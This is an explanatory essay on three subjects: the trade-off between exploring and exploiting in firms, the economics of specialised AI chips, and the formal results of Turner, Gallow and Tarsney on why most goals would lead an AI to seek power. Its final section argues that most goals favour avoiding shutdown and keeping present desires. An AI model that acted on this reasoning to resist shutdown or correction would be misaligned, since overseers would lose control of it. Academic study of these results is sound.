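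The last column shows that switching lowers the total cost only if the firm still has to make about as many units as it has already made. A firm with 500 left to make should keep the method it knows. A firm with 10,000 left should switch, but a short trial will lead it to keep the old method. A new company with no experience of either method would choose the better one. Its 1,000th unit would cost about $6.50, while the older firm's 2,000th would cost about $8.70.

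Levitt and March note that an organisation is less likely to stay in the trap if the new method is much better or quick to learn. If the new method's cost fell by 30% with each doubling of cumulative output instead of 20%, it would drop below the old firm's $11 after 28 units. Their examples are the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine, though economists have since disputed whether the keyboard is inferior.

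Practice also makes results more predictable, which March argued can be a disadvantage when only the winner is rewarded. Suppose each firm's product gets a score that averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the firm with the highest score wins the whole market. One firm refines its methods until its average is 105 and its standard deviation is only 5.

| Number of rivals | Chance of winning before refining | Chance of winning after refining |
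|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 9% | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.06% |

The refined firm's better average helps it against one rival, but with a hundred rivals the winner will probably need a score above 120, which the refined firm almost never gets. Refining would still be right for a firm that only needs to avoid coming last.

### Strengths that become weaknesses

In 1992, Dorothy Leonard-Barton introduced the term "core rigidity" for a strength that gets in the way of something new. She studied 20 product or process development projects in five firms. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Core capabilities and core rigidities*, she described a firm's distinctive strength as consisting of technical systems, skills, managerial systems and values. All four help projects that resemble the firm's earlier work and can obstruct those that do not.

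In Leonard-Barton's cases, the departments behind a firm's past successes had the most prestige, and project members from other departments struggled to get their advice taken. Some teams abandoned projects that did not fit the firm's existing strengths, some fell back on those strengths, and some moved the new work away from people used to the old work. We can learn from twenty cases how this happens, but not how often. Leonard-Barton thought values were the hardest of a capability's four parts to change, and Polaroid's response to digital photography shows why.

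Polaroid sold instant cameras and the film for them. According to lecture slides by Michael Davies for a course at MIT, its sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. The slides quote its managers' belief that "all the money is in the software", by which they meant the film. The managers also believed that long, expensive research created its own market. The SX-70 camera, launched in 1972, had taken eight and a half years and $500 million to develop.

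Although digital cameras use no film, Polaroid developed one with a sensor of its own design that recorded nearly two million pixels. Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000* dates a prototype to 1992, but the company did not announce the camera until March 1996. A reviewer at EPI-Centre was surprised that a company so experienced in instant pictures had taken so long to enter the market. In 1998 Polaroid announced a cheaper model, then cancelled it and sold cameras from outside suppliers instead. It filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

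Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied Polaroid and concluded that managers' beliefs about their business directed the company's search for new products and shaped which abilities it built. Polaroid had the technical skill to make a digital camera, but its managers' belief that profit came from film hindered the company from using that skill. More research would not have solved this, because the company had already done the exploring and failed to exploit what it found.

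Polaroid had no physical asset that forced it to wait, unlike a steelmaker, whose plant can force it to keep making steel. But the case does not show that an earlier launch would have saved the company. Digitalkameramuseum mentions several reasons for the delay besides management, and a digital camera without film might never have earned what instant film did. Similar doubts apply to Kodak, which business writers cite most often as a victim of inertia. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) challenges that account and traces the company's long effort to renew itself.

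### Do companies that explore more do better?

Case studies cannot show whether companies in general explore too little. Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009) examined this question in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, using 279 manufacturing and information technology firms from the 1989 Standard & Poor's 500, an index of large American companies. In 258,513 Reuters news items about these firms from 1989 to 2004, they counted words that March had used to describe exploration, such as "search", "risk" and "discover", and words he had used for exploitation, such as "efficiency" and "production". They used the share of exploratory words to measure how much each firm explored each year.

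They compared this share with the firm's later market value divided by the book value of its assets. Market value should reflect investors' long-run expectations as well as this year's profit. The ratio rose with exploration up to a point and then fell. Their estimates imply that the best share of exploratory words in an industry with average research spending is about 73%. The effect was small in such industries, negligible where research spending was low, and substantial where it was high. About 80% of the firms were below the best level.

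The evidence that too much exploration does harm is weaker than the evidence that a little more helps, because the estimate of the downturn is only marginally significant. The measure is also crude. When people classified the business activities of 14 companies by hand, their results had a correlation of 0.52 with the word counts. The 73% is a share of words in news stories, not of a budget, and journalists may find a discovery more newsworthy than a cheaper production line. The study gives managers a reason to suspect they explore too little, particularly in research-heavy industries, but it does not show how much they should spend on exploration.

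### When exploring more is a mistake

The stories of Polaroid and Kodak are well known because both companies were once successful. Firms that invested in a new technology that never worked are easier to forget, and many failed before anyone wrote a case study about them. Uotila and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing firms by their size in 1989 rather than by what happened to them later. But their sample still leaves out every small company that explored and never grew.

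Exploration can also trap a firm. *The myopia of learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes a cycle in which a failure leads a firm to search for something new, which also fails and leads to more search. In the learning-curve example, a firm that moved to another equally good method after every ten units would pay about $38 a unit forever, because it would never get past the expensive early stage.

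Managers often assume that a company in a changing market should explore more. *Chasing a Moving Target* (Posen and Levinthal, 2012) tests this with a model of 25,000 organisations. In each of 500 periods, an organisation picks one of ten options, each with an unknown chance of success, and judges the options by their past results. Some organisations nearly always pick the option that looks best, while the most exploratory switch about every second period.

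When nothing changed, organisations that explored moderately earned the most, succeeding 78% of the time. Those that explored the most formed the most accurate beliefs but earned less, because they seldom acted on what they knew.

Posen and Levinthal then added random shocks that reset the options' chances of success. The best amount of exploration rose slightly when shocks were rare, but fell when they came more often than about once in 50 to 100 periods. Shocks make old knowledge out of date, which is a reason to explore, but they also shorten the useful life of anything the organisation discovers.

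Shocks also caused organisations to switch more often without any change in their policy. An option that had looked excellent began to do worse than expected, so the others no longer seemed much worse, and the organisation moved between them. Managers who decide to explore more after a shock may therefore be adding to an increase that is already under way.

LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, objected that the organisations in this model average all their past results, including those from before a shock. When they let organisations discard old results if recent ones looked different, the best amount of exploration fell steadily as shocks became more frequent, with no initial rise. This strengthens the case against responding to constant change with more exploration, and suggests that forgetting outdated evidence is a useful way to adapt.

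Posen and Levinthal illustrate the argument with two carmakers. When oil prices rose after 2007, General Motors put much more effort into an electric car, the Volt. By the time it went on sale in 2010, oil was cheaper and a recession had made buyers careful about price. Ford kept some electric research going but concentrated on improving its petrol engines and adapting a successful European model. Posen and Levinthal acknowledge that the Volt might still have paid off if fuel prices rose again, so the comparison shows the risk of exploring in an unstable market but doesn't establish which company was right.

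Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how long its result stays useful. Suppose trying a new method costs a firm $12,000 in lost earnings and has a one in four chance of revealing an improvement that earns an extra $4,000 a month. On average, the trial earns $1,000 for each month the firm can use the result, so it pays only if the result stays useful for more than 12 months.

If there is a 5% chance each month that conditions change and make the discovery worthless, the discovery will last 20 months on average and the firm should run the trial. At 10%, it will last only 10 months on average and the firm should not. A firm that plans to withdraw the product after a year should not run the trial even at 5%, because it could expect only about nine months of use.

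The same reasoning applies to anyone running out of time, and it would affect an AI whose goal had a deadline. A visitor with a month in a city should try unfamiliar restaurants in the first week, when they can still return to a good one many times. On the last evening, they should go back to the best one they have found.

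## Why is computing moving from general-purpose processors to specialised AI chips?

Designing a chip for one kind of calculation costs tens of millions of dollars, and the chip cannot be changed once it is made, so the investment pays off only if the chip stays useful for long enough. For decades, general-purpose processors improved so quickly that they soon overtook most specialised ones. They now improve much more slowly, so specialised chips keep their advantage for longer, and companies run most of their AI work on chips that can do fewer things than an ordinary processor but do them far faster.

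### What a general-purpose processor spends its circuits on

A general-purpose processor, or CPU, has to run any program, so its designers can't know which calculation will come next. They therefore use much of the chip for circuits that do no arithmetic. Some fetch and decode instructions, and others predict which instructions will follow so that the processor can start on them early. Another large area is the cache, which keeps data close to the arithmetic circuits. Without it the processor would often be idle, because it can do millions of calculations in the time it takes to fetch data from a hard drive.

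Such techniques brought large gains for many years, but the computer architect John Hennessy (2020) argued that processors had reached the limit of how much heat they could get rid of, and that caches were bringing diminishing returns.

An accelerator is a chip that leaves out much of this machinery and uses the space for arithmetic. It suits calculations in which many steps can run at the same time, the steps come in a regular order, the work needs few trips to memory, and the numbers need fewer digits of precision (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*).

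The matrix arithmetic in neural networks suits specialised chips well. Each output of a network's layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, so a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs needs 16 million multiplications. None of them depends on the result of another, so thousands can run at once. The order of operations is the same every time, so the chip doesn't have to predict what comes next. Rounding the weights usually changes the network's answers very little, so the chip can use circuits for shorter numbers, which are smaller and use less energy.

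Graphics processors, or GPUs, are the most common accelerators. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel server CPU, which does 28 calculations at a time, with an Nvidia GPU that does 3,584. The GPU's clock runs at about a third of the speed, so overall it does roughly 40 to 50 times as many calculations a second. Its memory delivers almost ten times as much data a second, but each item takes at least six times as many clock cycles to arrive. The GPU is therefore much faster at multiplying matrices but slower at programs in which each step depends on the one before.

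### When does a specialised chip pay for itself?

Thompson and Spanuth model a buyer who can have one specialised chip or, for the same money, a series of general chips that keep getting better. A general chip costs $100, $50 for manufacturing and $50 for its share of design and factory costs, and the buyer replaces it every four years. A specialised chip also costs $50 to manufacture, but its makers must spread a design cost of about $30 million over far fewer chips. If they sell 83,000, each costs about $411, enough to buy general chips for more than 16 years.

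The specialised chip is the better choice if it does more computing over those years than the general chips would. The two are equal when

speed advantage = (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

Here *T* is the number of years that the general chips would last, and *r* is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the yearly improvement in general chips. With *N* specialised chips sold, the costs above give

T = 2 × (1 + $30 million/($50 × N))

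The table shows how many specialised chips makers must sell to break even. The performance per dollar of general-purpose chips improved by about 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by only about 8% a year from 2008 to 2013.

| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Sales needed if general chips improve by 48% a year | Sales needed if they improve by 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
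| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

When general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, they become about 600 times as fast over 16 years, so a specialised chip that sells 83,000 units has to start 100 times as fast to break even. At 8% a year, general-purpose chips become only about three and a half times as fast over the same period, and a specialised chip with similar sales needs to start only twice as fast. Committing to a specialised chip means giving up the option to buy a better general-purpose one later, and that option has lost most of its value as improvement has slowed.

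Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting software adds about $11 a line to the cost. Adapting a program of 100,000 lines therefore costs about $1 million, which hardly changes the figures in the table. Adapting one the size of Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million and multiply every figure in the table by nearly 18. A firm that has paid to rewrite its software would have to pay again to move back, so it's likely to stay with the specialised chip even if general chips start to improve faster.

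In the model, the buyer uses the specialised chip for 17 years if sales are 81,000 and for 82 years if sales are 15,000. AI methods change much faster. If the chip instead became useless after five years, the buyer could spend the same money over those years on general chips running side by side. With sales of 81,000 and general chips improving by 8% a year, the specialised chip would then have to be about four times as fast as a general chip to be worth buying, instead of twice as fast. With sales of 15,000, it would have to be only 20 times as fast, instead of 100. A short life therefore makes chips with a modest speed advantage harder to justify but matters little for those with a huge one, provided the work can run on many chips at once.

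### What happens to those who stay on general chips?

General processors improved so quickly partly because so many people bought them. Each generation's sales paid for the next, and the better chips attracted new buyers. Thompson and Spanuth (2019) argue that this cycle can reverse. When large users move to specialised chips, general chips bring in less money to pay for improvements. They then improve more slowly, which gives more users a reason to switch.

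Users who cannot move to specialised chips end up in what Thompson and Spanuth call the "slow lane". The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* gives databases and climate modelling as two of their examples. Databases are widely used, but their calculations do not suit a specialised chip. Climate modelling could benefit from one, but its market is too small to pay for it. Thousands of small users might together buy enough chips, but would find it hard to organise a joint order. Cloud companies can help these small users by paying for the design and renting out the chips.

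The rising cost of chip factories makes the cycle worse. The cost of a leading factory rose by 11% a year for 25 years, while the chip market grew by about 5% a year, and the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 25 to four. But the same factories can make both specialised and general-purpose chips. If sales of AI chips fund new factories, makers of general-purpose chips benefit too, and users of those chips may fall behind less than Thompson and Spanuth feared.

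### How much do today's AI chips commit to?

Of the specialised chips, GPUs commit their owners least to a single use. If neural networks fell out of use, GPUs could still simulate molecules, and the main risk to their owners is that newer GPUs will make their chips obsolete. In Nvidia's own tests in 2017, GPUs outperformed CPUs by five times on some physics and oil-exploration software and by more than 35 times on a neural network that recognises images. Thompson and Spanuth found independently that supercomputers with specialised processors, mainly GPUs, were improving their calculations per watt almost five times as fast as those without.

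Google went further with its tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip only for neural networks. In 2013, it calculated that it would need twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It estimated that the TPU's gain equalled seven years of Moore's Law, the trend by which chip performance doubled about every two years at constant cost. Seven years of that doubling is a factor of about 11. Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba also invested early in their own processors. Such companies' own data centres can provide the sales that Thompson and Spanuth's model requires. A TPU would become obsolete if AI researchers moved to methods that use little matrix arithmetic.

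Other companies sell chips designed for fast inference, which means running a finished model. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts Cerebras at about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for one user on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, compared with about 600 for Groq and 230 for Nvidia's H200 GPU. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology in a deal reported at $20 billion.

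The startup Etched designed its Sohu chip for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Etched claims that a server with eight Sohu chips can replace 160 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and produce more than 500,000 tokens a second, based on one model under conditions it chose. A better type of network would make the chip obsolete, and Etched says it would then build a chip for the new type.

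Taalas, a company in Toronto, has taken specialisation furthest by building one model's weights into the chip. A language model uses its weights to generate every token. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 8 gigabytes at one byte each, so a chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory can generate only about 500 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic is. Taalas's HC1 chip stores these weights in its transistors, so it doesn't have to read them from memory.

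In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, claims that the company's chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for one user, nearly ten times as fast as the best rival, at a twentieth of the cost to build and a tenth of the power. Taalas measured its own chip, but used Nvidia's figure for the H200 and a testing firm's figures for several rivals. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) describes trying the public demonstration on ordinary questions. The speed was 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second, close to Taalas's claim, but that figure came from the demonstration itself.

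The comparison also overstates the chip's advantage in two ways. A GPU usually answers many users at once, because one reading of the weights can serve them all, so its total output is much higher than its output for one user. Taalas also stored each weight in only 3 or 6 bits, which Bajic accepts made the answers somewhat worse.

| Chip | What it commits to | Claimed gain | Who measured it | What would make it obsolete |
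|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Arithmetic that can run in parallel | 5 to 35 times a CPU's speed | Nvidia | Better GPUs |
| Google's TPU | Neural networks | Seven years of Moore's Law | Google | AI that uses little matrix arithmetic |
| Cerebras and Groq chips | Running neural networks | About 9 and 3 times an H200's speed for one user | A testing firm for the two chips, Nvidia for the H200 | Better GPUs or a change in methods |
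| Etched's Sohu | Transformers | One chip for 20 H100s | Etched | A better type of network |
| Taalas's HC1 | One model | 73 times an H200's speed for one user | Taalas, with Nvidia's figure for the H200 | A better model |

The figures measure different things, so they don't show how much each further step of specialisation gains. The last column shows more clearly how the risk grows. Researchers release better models far more often than they invent a better type of network.

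Taalas aims to make its model-specific chips cheap to replace. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change for a new model, and Taalas says the work takes about two months. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, break-even sales fall in proportion to the design cost, so a new version that costs a tenth as much to design needs only a tenth of the sales. The first chip took much longer, appearing 19 months after the July 2024 release of the model it runs, according to Willison's *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026).

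Suppose Taalas's figure means that its hard-wired chip costs a twentieth as much as a GPU for the same output, and that a GPU lasts five years. Leaving out power, the hard-wired chip is cheaper if people use its model for more than three months. If the real advantage is only five to one, the model would have to stay in use for more than a year. A year of use is plausible for a model that sorts customer emails, but much less so for one that has to be among the best available.

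The chipmaker AMD bought Taalas in 2026 for a reported price of up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions (*AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, 2026). AMD plans to use Taalas's chips alongside its GPUs. A customer could then hedge by hard-wiring the models it expects to keep and running the rest on GPUs.

### Does hardware decide which ideas win?

A chip designed for today's methods makes other methods look worse. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that specialised chips make it more expensive to try unusual ideas.

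Neural networks, for example, looked like a failure for about 15 years because researchers lacked a suitable chip. Researchers had worked on them since the late 1950s, but many lost interest in the 1990s because computers couldn't handle even modest ones. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best entry a year earlier. Its creators ran it on GPUs, chips originally developed to draw computer graphics.

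The same thing could now happen to rivals of the transformer. If a new type of network needs half as many calculations but runs them at a tenth of the speed on existing accelerators, it will take five times as long as a transformer, and researchers will probably drop it. If everyone used chips like Sohu, a new network on a GPU would have to beat a transformer that had a twentyfold advantage. *Organizational Learning* describes the same trap in firms, where practice with an old method makes a better one look worse.

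*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it. Designers who build chips only for transformers may neglect text diffusion, even if it would be better in the long run. But the paper also notes that concentrating on what current hardware does well can speed up progress, as it did after AlexNet.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware design, and advises them to develop algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available. Google's TPU is an example of this influence, since the company designed it after neural networks had succeeded. But this influence helps ideas that have already attracted attention, and researchers have little evidence to show a chipmaker for an idea that nobody has been able to test at full size.

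It is hard to know how often good ideas fail because they don't suit the available chips, since researchers seldom learn what an abandoned method would have achieved on a chip made for it. The argument that this happens is strongest as a reason for keeping some general hardware, because a laboratory that owns only transformer chips has given up the option to test other methods.

### How many years do AI chips keep their value?

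Investors disagree about how long AI chips stay useful. A technology company's estimate affects the profit it reports, because the company spreads a chip's cost over its expected life, which accountants call depreciation. In Rajgopal's (2026) example from *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, a $40,000 chip adds $10,000 to yearly expenses if the company expects it to last four years and $5,000 if it expects eight.

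The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 because they overestimate how long their chips will last. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) reports that Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years in January 2025, which added $2.59 billion to that year's profit.

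The chips last well. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that cloud companies retired several older types of Nvidia GPU seven to nine years after launch, although the chips still worked. In one academic computing cluster, engineers replaced fewer than 1% of the GPUs a year. But some of the records cover only a few months, and GPUs in other data centres may run under heavier loads.

A chip that works may still earn little. Suppose the $40,000 chip earns $20,000 in its first year and 40% less in each year after that. It would earn about $47,700 over six years, two-thirds of it in the first two. A company that spreads the cost evenly over six years would report a profit of about $13,300 on the chip in the first year and a loss of about $2,300 in the fourth. Zeoli argues that GPUs earn most of their money early, and that no large cloud company's accounts reflect this.

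So far, old chips have kept their value better than Burry expected. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, cites the rents customers pay for older GPUs as evidence against him. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than a year earlier because computing power was still scarce. He runs one of the largest fleets of these chips, so he has an interest in saying so, but the rents are consistent with his claim.

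Scarcity may not last. If new chips do 30% more work per dollar each year, $1 will buy nearly three times as much computing after four years. Without a shortage, a four-year-old chip should then sell for about a third of its original price, or less if it also uses more electricity. Burry could therefore be wrong about 2026 and right about later years.

Lenders have to estimate how much they could recover if a borrower failed. Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset* reports that some banks count on GPUs holding value for only three to four years, while Nvidia says its best GPUs can earn money for up to ten. Nvidia also cites the valuation firm Barkr's estimate of nine to ten years for its GB300 systems, though nobody has yet owned one for that long. Many lenders rely instead on payments from the borrower's customers. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, raised $8.5 billion based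 largely on Meta's contractual payments.

The dispute is mostly about GPUs, which are the easiest AI chips to move to another user or model. A hard-wired chip like the HC1 has almost no other use once nobody wants its model, so its owner should write off the cost over the model's expected life, even if the silicon would work for a decade. The long depreciation periods that might be right for a GPU would be far too long for an HC1.

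### A narrow chip can run a general model

These chips are specialised in the operations they perform, which is different from being specialised in what people can use them for. A TPU does little except matrix arithmetic, yet the models it runs can translate, write programs and answer questions about medicine. The HC1 runs a single model, but CNX Software could ask it why the sky is blue and then tell it to write a book about the meaning of life. (It produced an outline of 14 chapters in 0.064 seconds.)

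A general-purpose processor can handle many tasks because it can run many programs. An AI accelerator can do so because of the weights of the model it runs, with users choosing the task by writing an instruction in ordinary language. Buying an accelerator is therefore a bet on a way of computing, much more than on a particular use.

The chess robot's specialised hardware would be narrow in both the operations it performs and the goals it serves, whereas transformer chips, though narrow in their operations, could serve almost any goal that a language model can help with. An observer therefore cannot tell from a list of a chip's operations how much its owner has committed.

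Taalas lets customers adjust the model on its hard-wired HC1 chip slightly with small sets of extra weights, but they cannot replace the model. If a developer finds a serious fault in a model that runs on GPUs, it can retrain the model and load the new weights onto the same machines. The owner of a hard-wired chip whose model has a fault that small adjustments cannot correct has to make new chips or keep using the faulty model.

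## Do most goals give an AI a reason to keep its options open?

A laboratory might keep some GPUs alongside its hard-wired chips because it cannot tell which models it will want next year. Omohundro and Bostrom expect a capable AI to gather general-purpose resources whatever its goal, but they support this with examples rather than proofs. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) set out to prove part of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and showed that, in many environments, most goals make it best for an AI to move to a position from which it can reach more outcomes.

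### Measuring power

The setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). It consists of states, the actions an agent can take in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward on average, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor.

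Turner and colleagues fixed the environment and asked what the best policies for many different reward functions have in common, whereas researchers usually fix the reward function and look for the best policy.

Suppose a robot stands in a hallway with two doors that lock behind it. The left door opens into the kitchen. The right door opens onto a landing with three more doors, to a library, an attic and a garage. Once the robot enters any of these four rooms, it stays there for good. Each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others.

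Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state *s* (in capitals, to distinguish it from the everyday word) as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, V\*(s) is the total discounted reward the best policy collects starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for *s*. The average is over all the reward functions under consideration. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and cannot change that reward. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a discounted average reward per step, so a robot that stays forever in a room worth 0.6 per step scores 0.6.

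The kitchen's POWER is 1/2, the average of a random number between 0 and 1. On the landing, the robot can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such numbers averages 3/4. The landing has more POWER because a robot there can do well under a wider range of goals.

### Why the larger set of outcomes usually wins

Each of the four rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right door is best for three goals in four. (This assumes a patient robot, for which the moment spent on the landing hardly counts.)

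The rewards do not have to be evenly spread. Take any goal, such as one that gives the four rooms rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 1. Those rewards can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. The kitchen gets the 10 in six of them, and the right door is best in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues prove their general result by swapping rewards in this way. If a goal makes the kitchen best, exchanging the kitchen's reward with the library's produces a goal that makes the library best. Every goal that favours the left door therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so goals favouring the left cannot be the majority. The proof works whenever the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, with the states relabelled. It shows only that goals favouring the side with more options are at least as common as goals favouring the other side, and how much more common they are depends on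 the case.

One version of the theorem holds for every discount factor, but the two sets of options being compared have to match closely, including the paths that lead to each outcome. Another version compares only the places where an agent could settle. It applies to many more environments, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future.

The claim about shutdown rests on this second version. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but ignoring its score. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of states where the player could settle. Most reward functions therefore make it best to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's score. An AI that its developers can switch off is in a similar position if being switched off leads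 to one outcome and staying on leaves many available.

Most robots will not settle in the attic either, because they could choose any of the other three rooms. Shutdown matters more because a robot cannot leave it. A robot can pause in a room on its way to a better one, but it has to avoid shutdown altogether if its goal is to end up anywhere else.

### When more power is a detour

The best policies do not always seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which the move towards more POWER is best for only one goal in three.

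Three rooms in a row, with doors that open only forwards, give the same figures. A robot outside can enter the first or second room directly, and it can stay in any room it reaches. Its POWER is 3/4 in the first room, because it can still reach all three, and 2/3 in the second, because it can reach only two. But entering the first room is best only if the robot wants to stay there. If it prefers the second or third room, it gets there sooner by skipping the first.

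An option also helps only if the agent can find it. In another of their examples, one branch leads to two outcomes that are easy to reach. The other leads to three, but two of those each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that has not discovered those actions knows of two outcomes on the first branch and one on the second, so the branch with fewer outcomes will look better to it for two-thirds of goals.

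### The observer is uncertain, and the robot is not

In the hallway example, the three-in-four estimate comes from an observer who does not know the robot's goal, but the robot does. If it wants the garage, it crosses the landing, enters the garage and lets the other doors lock. Its POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2, but it has lost nothing it wanted. If it wants the kitchen, it goes left, even though the landing has more POWER.

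POWER is calculated by finding the best policy for each reward function and then averaging the results, so it is an average over many agents, each of which knows its own goal from the start. The workshop owner made a similar calculation, averaging what the best tool would earn over seasons of wood and seasons of metal. But the owner did not know which season was coming, so for the owner that average was the value of waiting. The landing's POWER exceeds the kitchen's by 1/4, but no robot in the hallway gains that extra 1/4. A robot that wanted the garage would refuse to pay a small fee to keep the library and attic unlocked.

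Turner and colleagues first describe their probabilities as the beliefs of someone unsure what goal an agent will have. They add that their results do not depend on this uncertainty, because the swapping argument also works for a single known goal. In that case, "most" refers to most rearrangements of that goal's rewards. On either reading, the agent is certain of its own goal.

In a predictable world, an agent with a known goal keeps options open only when its preferred route happens to pass through them. Suppose a robot must pass through a series of two-way forks to reach one of 16 rooms. It gives up half of its remaining options at each fork, going from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. Under the theorem, an observer has no reason to expect one direction over the other at any fork, because both sides lead to the same number of rooms. An agent that is unsure about the world, or about what it will want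 later, can have its own reason to keep options open, as an investor does.

### What would an agent with random desires do?

Gallow uses decision theory to study the same question. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with random desires. An observer has the same expectation of how much she likes each possible future, and learning how much she likes one would give no information about how much she likes the others.

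He warns that something can help an agent without being worth pursuing. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving her own mind would only delay her. Being a billionaire might help him with his own aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take more time than the money is worth to him. In the hallway example, a moderate penalty of 0.25 for going through the right door would reduce the share of goals that favour it from three-quarters to about half.

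Gallow still finds three biases in what Sia is likely to choose, including one towards preserving her desires. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and choose between two prizes, or change her desires in a way that will make her take the first prize. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two futures, and changing them gives her a single one. If she values these three futures independently, keeping her desires is best for two-thirds of goals. There are exceptions, such as Gallow's example of an agent who can achieve her goal only by letting it change. She wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want only to press the right button, and pressing that makes her want the left one again.

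Sia is also biased towards choices that leave her more options later. Suppose one prize is available each day, and she can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. If there are five prizes, she should wait on the first day unless that day's prize is her favourite, so the chance that she waits is 80%. She already knows which prize she wants, so she is not waiting to find out.

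This bias need not protect Sia's life. In another of Gallow's examples, she can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. She is much more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices. But this depends on her caring about how many rounds she plays. If she cared only about ending up alive or dead, she would be as likely to choose safety immediately as to play until she died.

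The remaining bias is towards choices that leave less to chance. Sia rates a gamble by averaging how much she likes its possible outcomes, and averages vary less than single values, so a gamble is less likely to be her favourite or least favourite option. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia has three options that leave different amounts to chance, and she has about a 38%, 33% and 29% probability of choosing them, in order from the least left to chance to the most.

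### When the biases conflict

Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. In the comments on his earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, a critic objected that this leaves open how her plans are likely to begin. In the hallway example, the robot has four complete plans, one for each room, and either of any two is equally likely to be the better one, but three of the four begin with the right door. Similarly, most of Sia's best plans could begin with improving her technology.

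Earlier in the exchange, the critic described an agent that could improve its technology or gather resources early on, and Gallow replied that two of the biases he identified conflict here. More plans begin with a step that opens up later choices, which makes that step more likely. But those plans often leave more to chance, which makes them less likely. He did not know which effect would be stronger in the critic's example.

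Either can be. Suppose the left door leads to a choice between two certain outcomes, the right door leads to a choice between three options, and the values Sia places on outcomes follow a bell curve.

| What each option on the right leads to | Share of goals that favour the right door |
|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 60% |
| Two equally likely outcomes | 52% |
| Four equally likely outcomes | 44% |

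The right door always offers more options, but it is the better choice for most goals only when the results of those options are fairly predictable. This weakens the case for expecting an AI to improve its own mind because, as Gallow points out, Sia will not know what choices she will make once she is smarter.

Another commenter on the draft objected that an agent will probably value similar futures similarly, whereas Gallow assumes its values for them are unrelated. If the library, attic and garage were nearly identical storerooms, most realistic goals would rate them about the same, and the right door would be best for only about half of goals. Extra options therefore affect the prediction only if they differ in ways the agent cares about.

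### Can we rank positions by power without knowing the goal?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the agent's goals than Gallow does. The observer has no reason to expect the agent to prefer one outcome to another, and rules out only complete indifference. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and defines its power in a position as the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes.

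One position is clearly more powerful than another if it lets an agent do everything it could do in the other and more. An agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, practically every such agent will prefer it and accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney applies this to survival. A living agent can usually choose to do nothing, which leads to whatever would have happened if it had been destroyed. It therefore has at least as many options as a destroyed agent, and normally more.

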